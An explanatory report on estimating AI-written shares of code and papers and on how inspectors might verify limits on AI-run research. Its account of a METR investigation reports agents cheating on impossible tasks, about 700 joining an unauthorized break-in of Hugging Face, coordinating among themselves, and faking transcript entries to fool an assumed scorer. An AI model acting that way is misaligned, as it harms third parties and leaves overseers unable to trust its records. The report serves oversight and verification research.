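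Now suppose that people wrote all 10,000 files, but the company's unusual house style requires long explanatory comments, so the detector wrongly flags 10% of the files instead of 1%. An inspector who still uses the 1% figure would calculate (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.48 − 0.01) and conclude that AI wrote about 19% of the files.

The margin of error doesn't reflect this mistake. It would run from about 18% to 20%, and examining more files would narrow that range without correcting the estimate.

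A wrong true positive rate can be just as misleading. If engineers had used AI to fill gaps in every file, Xu and colleagues' detector would flag only about 11% of the files. The same formula would then give an AI-involved share of about 22% instead of 100%. From the flag rate alone, the inspector could hardly distinguish this company from the one with the unusual house style and no AI code.

### AI use in scientific papers

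Researchers can estimate AI use from changes in vocabulary, without training a classifier. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) counted how often words appeared in 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. It extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how often the word would have appeared in 2024 without language models, then compared the prediction with the actual figure.

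"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. The more common word "potential" appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts, which suggests that AI had processed at least that many. Groups of words gave higher figures. The share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 rarer words was 13.6 percentage points above the prediction, and the gap was 13.4 points for a separate group of ten common words. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

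This is a minimum because some AI-edited abstracts contain none of the chosen words. In the correction formula, a chosen word acts as a flag, and the predicted frequency is the false positive rate. The numerator is the actual frequency minus the predicted frequency. The researchers couldn't calculate the denominator because they didn't know the true positive rate.

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) set the true positive rate to 1, its highest possible value. This still gives a minimum, but one higher than the difference between the observed and predicted frequencies. For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with a predicted 33%. The difference is 17 points, and dividing it by 1 − 0.33 raises the minimum to 25%. They then use groups of words large enough that almost every AI-edited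 paper should contain at least one, and treat the result as an estimate, not just a minimum.

They applied this to about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They estimated that by December 2025, authors had used AI in 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. The figure for full papers is higher partly because it counts AI use anywhere in the paper, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote 89% of the text. For random 255-word passages, the estimates were 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

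Other researchers use mixture models, which require samples of AI writing. They measure word frequencies in human papers and in AI text they generate themselves, then find the mix of the two that best matches published papers. Holzwarth and colleagues report that Weixin Liang and colleagues used this method to estimate AI use in computer science abstracts on a preprint site, and that Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta used a similar method on the same kind of abstracts.

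| Material | Method | Estimated share with AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Excess words, Kobak and colleagues | At least 13.5% |
| Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | Corrected excess words, Holzwarth and colleagues | 31% |
| Biomedical full papers, 2024 | Corrected excess words, Holzwarth and colleagues | 52% |
| Computer science abstracts, January 2024 | Mixture, Geng and Trotta | 35% |
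| Computer science abstracts, February 2024 | Mixture, Liang and colleagues | 18% |
| Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | Mixture, Liang and colleagues | 23% |

The two figures for biomedical abstracts are compatible, since 13.5% is a minimum. The collections aren't identical, but most of the gap between the figures probably comes from the missing division.

The figures of 35% and 18% for computer science are harder to reconcile. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of models and prompts for the AI samples, which determines the assumed true positive rate. Suppose a word appears in 10% of human abstracts and 20% of recent ones. If it appears in 60% of the AI samples, the estimated AI share is 20%. If a different prompt is used and the word appears in only 35% of the samples, the estimate doubles to 40%.

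Estimates from commercial detectors also depend on how AI is assumed to have been used. In Karr and colleagues' data, Pangram flagged 9.6% of recent computer science abstracts and GPTZero flagged 6.0%. There were no false positives to subtract, so the estimated AI share is the flagged share divided by the fraction of AI abstracts the detector catches. Pangram caught 64% of abstracts that a model had improved and GPTZero caught 38%, which gives AI shares of 15% and 16%. Using their rates on new abstracts written by a model (97% and 84%) gives 10% and 7% instead. The closer agreement between the first two estimates suggests that authors mostly used AI for polishing, though it could also be chance.

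Surveys provide a check that doesn't depend on word choice. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used AI for writing assistance, close to their estimate of 77% for full papers that year. The survey supports the estimate only modestly because it covered just a few hundred people and wasn't limited to biomedical authors.

### AI-written code in public repositories

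Estimates for code vary even more, partly because researchers count different things.

| Material | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US contributors, December 2024 | Classifier, corrected for errors | 30.1% AI-written |
| Files in 1,000 popular repositories, 2022 to mid-2025 | Classifier, uncorrected | 25% to 45% flagged, depending on language |
| Pull requests in open-source AI research projects, spring 2026 | Visible traces of AI use | At least 17% |
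| New code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Companies' own reports | 75% or more AI-written |

The 30.1% figure comes from Daniotti and colleagues, who ran a classifier on 31 million Python functions and corrected the results with the formula above. They trained it on about 4,000 human-written functions, mostly from 2018, and AI versions of the same functions. Their estimate for 2020, before AI coding tools were available, was close to zero. This suggests the correction worked for 2020 code, but it doesn't show that the false positive rate was still accurate in 2024, because the way people write Python had changed in the six years since most of the training functions were written.

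The estimate is also old. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found about 300,000 commits marked as AI-written in 6,299 repositories, and the number rose sharply from mid-2025. Some of that rise may come from better marking, but the share of AI-written code is probably well above 30% by now.

The range of 25% to 45% comes from *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which treats the share of files its detector flagged as the rate of AI use. On a balanced test, the detector had a precision of 71.6% and a recall of 72.2%, which implies a false positive rate of about 29%. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate for TypeScript, the language with the most flags, from 45% to about 39%. For Java, the detector flagged 25% of files, but at that false positive rate it would have flagged about 29% even if people had written them all. The same correction therefore gives an impossible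 share of about −7%, so the test's error rates can't be right for these Java files.

The human code in that test dates from 2008 to 2010, so no language model wrote it, but it is a poor match for modern code. The timing of the flags is also a reason for doubt, because in two of the language groups they peaked in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers experimented with AI and then became more cautious, but false alarms seem more likely.

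In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran DetectCodeGPT, one of the likelihood-based detectors described earlier, on yearly snapshots of eight repositories. In the October 2021 snapshot of Go-github, a library maintained by Google, it flagged 82% of the code. AI tools can't have written nearly that much of it, and the researchers warn against reading the early figures as evidence of AI use. More than 60% of the flagged code they sampled from Go-github was test code, which tends to be repetitive.

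They suggest using the early figures as a baseline and measuring changes from it instead. But by 2025 the flagged share had fallen to 70% in Go-github, and from 41% to 26% in Kafka, a widely used data-processing system, while AI use was growing almost everywhere. One possible reason is that the detector flags AI code less often than it flags these projects' human code, so more AI code would lower the flag rate. Without knowing both error rates, an inspector can't tell whether a falling rate means less AI use or more.

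*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reaches its 17% figure by counting visible traces of AI use, without a classifier. The figure is a minimum because it misses AI work that left no such traces. If only 28% of AI work left them, as in the FormalFlow project, the true share would be about 60%. If half did, it would be 34%.

That could account for much of the gap between 17% and the 75% or more that the leading companies report. The rest may reflect heavier AI use at those companies or differences in what they count. A share of pull requests can't be compared directly with a share of new code, because AI-assisted pull requests may be larger than others. Bodkin and colleagues give the companies' figures as reported, and outsiders can't check them because they have no access to the code.

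Counting projects gives another estimate. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active repositories in October 2026 and collected agent instruction files from about 6,000 of them, roughly a quarter. These files don't show how much code the agents wrote.

### Errors that more data can't remove

All these estimates depend on assumptions that an inspector would have to check for the company in question.

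One assumption is that the detector's errors are independent. Real code contains many near-copies, and a detector that wrongly flags one will probably flag the others. When Ji and colleagues compared whole files in Go-github, about 98% of the flagged code had duplicates elsewhere in the repository. If the 10,000 files in the earlier example were 500 groups of 20 near-copies, the margin of error would grow from 1.8 points to about 8. Sampling fewer, more varied files would lose little information.

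The estimate also assumes that the human baseline contains no AI-written code. Recent code may contain unmarked AI work, which raises the apparent false positive rate and lowers the estimate. If 5% of the supposedly human files were AI-written, a company with the same 5% share would appear to have no AI code. Older code avoids this problem, but human style drifts over time, as the commit studies found. Mao and colleagues reduce both problems by taking human samples from the same project shortly before its first known AI-assisted commit, though developers could have used AI earlier without noting it in a comment.

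The estimates for papers are very sensitive to drift because their word lists are so broad. In one version of Holzwarth and colleagues' analysis, 83% of the 2022 papers already contained at least one listed word, and by 2025 the figure was 95%. Using 83% as the baseline gives an AI share of about 71%. But if people had picked up some of these words from AI, raising the rate in human-written papers to 90%, the share would be only 50%.

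People may also avoid words that have become known as signs of AI, which would push the estimate the other way. The researchers think such changes are smaller and slower than the direct effects of AI editing, but their validation used simulated papers with a known human baseline, so it doesn't test this.

The true positive rate can also differ between groups. The estimated AI share of 2025 papers was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere. Heavier AI use may not explain the whole gap. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be better at noticing and removing words that AI overuses. Similarly, some engineers at a company could edit AI code much more heavily than others.

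Deliberate imitation is a bigger problem for an inspector than for these researchers, because most people who write public code and papers have little reason to distort a population estimate, while a company under a ban would have one. If the company's AI code resembled its engineers' own work closely enough to halve the true positive rate to 24%, a codebase that was half AI-written would appear to be about 24% AI-written. Chakraborty and colleagues' result would still hold, since a detector built with knowledge of both styles could find any remaining difference given enough files. But the inspector would need samples of the disguised code to measure the new true positive rate, and only the company could provide them.

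## What an inspector could establish inside an AI developer

An inspector with access to an AI company can check its files against its project history, its logs and what its staff say. The facts the inspector needs depend on what the rule forbids, and the most detailed proposal doesn't forbid AI-written code.

### What the proposed limits forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, restricts research by subject. Article VIII covers better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and advances in designing or making AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. The agreement also bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs between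 10²² and 10²⁴.

Article VIII makes no distinction between research by people and research by AI. To enforce it, an inspector would need to know what the research was about, whether it took place after the ban began, and whether the authorities had approved it, none of which depends on who wrote the code.

The draft concentrates on preventing new training runs, partly because of a judgment in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much through their own research. It adds that once models can automate much of AI development, governments would also have to control how people use them, which is harder to check. The assumption about existing models' research ability now looks dated, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few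 days.

Scher's catalogue of verification methods includes some for this situation, such as having classifiers screen everything that models read and write for signs of forbidden research. AI-written training code could help show that somebody had used a model for forbidden work, but the inspector would first have to show that the work was forbidden.

Other proposals target AI-driven research itself. The planned US bill and the AI Safety Connect statement both concern recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for mandatory safety rules.

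| What the rule limits | What a violation depends on | What AI authorship of a file adds |
|---|---|---|
| Research into better training methods | The subject, the date and any approval | Almost nothing |
| Use of AI for forbidden research | The subject, and a model's part in the work | Evidence that somebody used a model |
| Research that AI runs by itself | Who chose the experiments and acted on the results | Very little |
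| AI's share of all research work | How much work AI did, by some agreed measure | One part of the total |

### How much of the work AI already does

Leading developers attribute at least 75% of their new code to AI, as noted earlier, and some projects contain no human-written code. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, an OpenAI team spent five months building one such product for internal use, with agents writing about a million lines in 1,500 pull requests.

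OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on research work. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in the company's research organization by mid-August, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the staff's. Running time is a crude measure, since an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful, but it shows how quickly the balance changed.

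A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on November 18. Agents now finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it isn't AI's share of OpenAI's research. The agents' success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

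With this much AI in ordinary use, even a perfect detector would be of little help in finding breaches. Suppose 2% of a company's files come from projects that AI ran by itself in breach of a rule, and that AI wrote all of those files and 75% of the files in permitted projects. Proving that AI wrote a particular file multiplies the odds that it came from a prohibited project by 1/0.75, or 1.33, which raises the probability from 2% to about 2.6%.

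OpenAI's September report says that people still set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. It sorts the agents' work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate) and finds that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the tokens they produce. This is only weak evidence for the company's account, because decisions don't take many tokens. An agent could choose every experiment in a project in a few hundred words and then write 50,000 lines of code to run them.

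### Checking the files and the history

Suppose a rule allows AI to write code and run experiments but requires a person to choose each experiment. An inspector suspects that a company let its agents run a three-month project on a new training method by themselves. The project has 400 code files, 2,000 commits and 150 training runs.

The inspector first draws a random sample of the files. The company controls which repositories the inspector can see, so the most important one may be missing. A signed record of all the company's code, dating from before the inspection, would make an omission easier to notice. Under Article VII of MIRI's draft, the company would also declare what its chips have run, and inspectors would rerun some of those jobs. If the supplied code gives clearly different results, it probably isn't the code the company ran, but small differences are weak evidence because training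 runs are rarely exactly repeatable.

An AI reviewer could then report whether the files contain a new training method, without revealing the company's secrets to the inspector. Scher warns that inspectors would have to make sure that nobody can trick the reviewer and that it isn't sabotaging the inspection. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, also acknowledges that it is difficult to verify whether AI work is benign or dangerous. Even a correct description of the method wouldn't show who thought of it.

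The project history shows dates, names and any attribution marks, all recorded in systems the company runs. It also gives a rough idea of the amount of work. Epoch AI had three models estimate the hours of work in each of 7,524 pull requests, then divided those hours among the days each contributor worked on the pull request. If the same method assigned one engineer 60 hours of work on a single day, AI almost certainly did most of that work.

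Epoch AI's method gives the models one pull request at a time, so it can't detect when code was copied from elsewhere. Epoch AI excluded six pull requests for this reason, but a company that often copies code between projects would have many more. Even an accurate estimate of 60 hours wouldn't prove a breach, because the rule in this example lets an engineer direct several agents at once.

### Running detectors and watermark checks

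The next step is to run detectors on the 400 files. Measuring the detectors' false positive rate requires recent code that people certainly wrote, and a company where most researchers use agents every day may have hardly any.

The inspector could ask engineers to write new code under observation. This would be slow, and the engineers might write differently when watched. If a detector flagged none of 300 such files, the inspector could conclude only that its false positive rate was probably below 1%.

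A company's private coding style can cause false alarms, as in the earlier example of long comments, but it can also make AI-written code harder to detect. The company's own models may have learned the style from its code, which would make their code look more like the engineers'.

If the project used unreleased models, the inspector would need the company to supply samples of code written by those models, and the company may no longer be able to. When outside researchers investigated misbehaving OpenAI agents in August 2026, they couldn't query the main model involved, an internal research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

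The inspector can also ask for a watermark check, although the company holds the keys and its internal models may not watermark their output. Even a clear positive from a detector or a watermark would prove little, since the rule allows AI to write the code.

### Comparing the logs

The logs are the first evidence in this inspection that bears directly on who chose the experiments. The model-usage logs contain the sessions between researchers and agents, and the computing logs can show when each of the 150 training runs started, on which chips and from whose account.

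OpenAI's September report illustrates how much a developer can learn from such records. The company counted how many agents each researcher ran at once and sorted the agents' work by type. It also estimated that researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's computing records also showed how work shifted after the company limited its Astra models to more secure research environments in August 2026. In the reinforcement learning work it analyzed, the computing power allocated to those models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. An inspector with similar records could see whether a supposedly halted project had continued under another name or with another model.

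For each training run, the inspector would look for the session that led to it and trace the idea back to the first message that proposed it. Sometimes it would be clear who chose the experiment, for example if a researcher described it in detail and an agent only set it up. In other cases, a researcher might have typed "go ahead" under a list of ten proposals. Whoever writes the rule would have to decide whether that counts as choosing the experiment.

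The timing of runs can also be evidence. If each run began within minutes of the last result, day and night for weeks, a person probably wasn't choosing them one at a time. But a simple script working through settings a person picked in advance would produce the same pattern.

The company controls both sets of logs, and they may be incomplete even if it is honest. OpenAI says its usage figures cover most but not all agent use, because its tools change so quickly. Scher expects that developers could fairly easily extend their existing classifiers to detect AI research. Proving to outsiders that the monitoring covers everything would be much harder.

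Some experiments might not appear in any monitored computing log. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft would allow up to 16 outside monitored facilities. Testing a method at full scale takes far more computing power, so an inspector might first see the method when the company used it in a large training run.

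### Interviewing the staff

Interviews are most useful after the inspector has read the logs. The inspector could pick ten of the 150 runs and ask the researchers separately who proposed each one, what alternatives they considered and why they continued after the result. If nobody can explain runs that the company attributes to its researchers, the agents probably chose them.

Researchers will make honest mistakes when interviewed about a model's role in their work. After months of exchanging ideas with a model, a researcher may remember its suggestion as their own. Others may be less candid because they fear losing their jobs or being prosecuted. Article IX of MIRI's draft would let a researcher's home country oversee the interview to prevent mistreatment, but having an official in the room could also make the researcher less willing to talk.

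Scher also suggests having at least five employees from different parts of a company regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. This would be cheap, but Scher thinks it would fail against a highly competent adversary.

None of the tests on files and logs can find a project if the inspector has no records of it. A whistleblower could be much more valuable because they can reveal that a repository or computing cluster is missing from the company's disclosures. Article X would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, offer them asylum and cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting.

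### What METR reconstructed from session records

An investigation at OpenAI shows how much outsiders can learn from session records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They describe their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

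The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. They worked out who had started the board, how the attack developed and why agents joined it by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

They could also separate what people had asked for from what the agents decided to do. Each agent had instructions to exploit one specific vulnerability in a piece of software. Many of these tasks were impossible, and the agents began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks.

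The records also showed how agents delegated work. One agent sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with that agent, directly or through others. An inspector could use the same method to trace a training experiment to the person or agent that first proposed it, which no detector can do from the finished code.

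This took a lot of access and help. OpenAI raised the researchers' usage limits and provided AI credits, of which they used about $400,000. It also let them return twice after a first visit planned for two days. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some project. On the third visit, with far more transcripts, they learned it was the name of an agent, usually the one handing out many of the assignments. An inspector with only the first set of transcripts could have misunderstood who was directing the work.

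The researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that the final records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, and about 7% contained faked entries. The agents had wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones.

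Agents faked the entries without OpenAI's approval, so an inspector who relies on session records would have to consider tampering by the agents as well as by the company.

The researchers also had far too much material to read and left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart. They say they might not have noticed if it had lied.

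OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the questions for the investigation, and it could remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They found the company very forthcoming, but an inspector investigating a possible crime couldn't count on that. According to The Decoder, METR has said a full investigation of an incident's causes could take weeks or months.

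### Deterrence and accusation

The case for forensic checks is that faking one record is much easier than faking them all consistently. A company that wanted to hide an AI-run project would need to keep its files, commits, model logs, computing logs and staff's statements consistent with one another. Scher argues that even unreliable signals, such as polygraph results, can be worth having if they prompt further investigation. A detector could similarly help an inspector decide which files to compare with the logs first.

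The risk of discovery could also deter companies from breaking the rule. If a company hid ten projects, and each had an independent 20% chance of leaving a discrepancy that an inspector noticed, the chance of at least one discovery would be about 89%. But the chances may not be independent. If the company controls the logging system, one change could hide all ten projects, and the chance of any discovery might stay close to 20%.

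Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative and sensitive to how credible the enforcement is. The estimate may not apply to a rule that allows the research but limits AI's part in it, because breaking that rule would look much more like everyday work.

The case against relying on these checks is strongest when somebody could go to prison, a penalty that Scher considers plausible. Records have gaps for innocent reasons. If ordinary logging faults leave 4% of honest training runs without a recorded request, a project with 150 runs will have about six such gaps. Six gaps would therefore not be unusual, and even an inspector who finds 30 still has to rule out a faulty logging system.

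MIRI's draft allows a surprise inspection only with credible information and the agreement of every member of an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own companies. If the request were based on a detector's flag on some training files, a reluctant government could easily justify refusing.

The skeptics have the better argument about accusations, because the forensic evidence in this example mostly concerns something the company is legally allowed to do. Discrepancies can justify more questions and wider access to the logs. To prove a breach, the inspector would need a session record showing an agent choosing the experiments, or a witness who saw it, preferably both.

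A rule requiring developers to register their research plans with the authorities before starting, as Scher suggests, could make the inspector's job easier. The inspector would compare the computing logs with the list of registered experiments, and an unregistered run would be a breach whether a person or an AI had planned it. Reviewers would still have to judge in advance where a piece of research might lead, which Scher considers inherently difficult, and the inspector would still need to know about all the chips.
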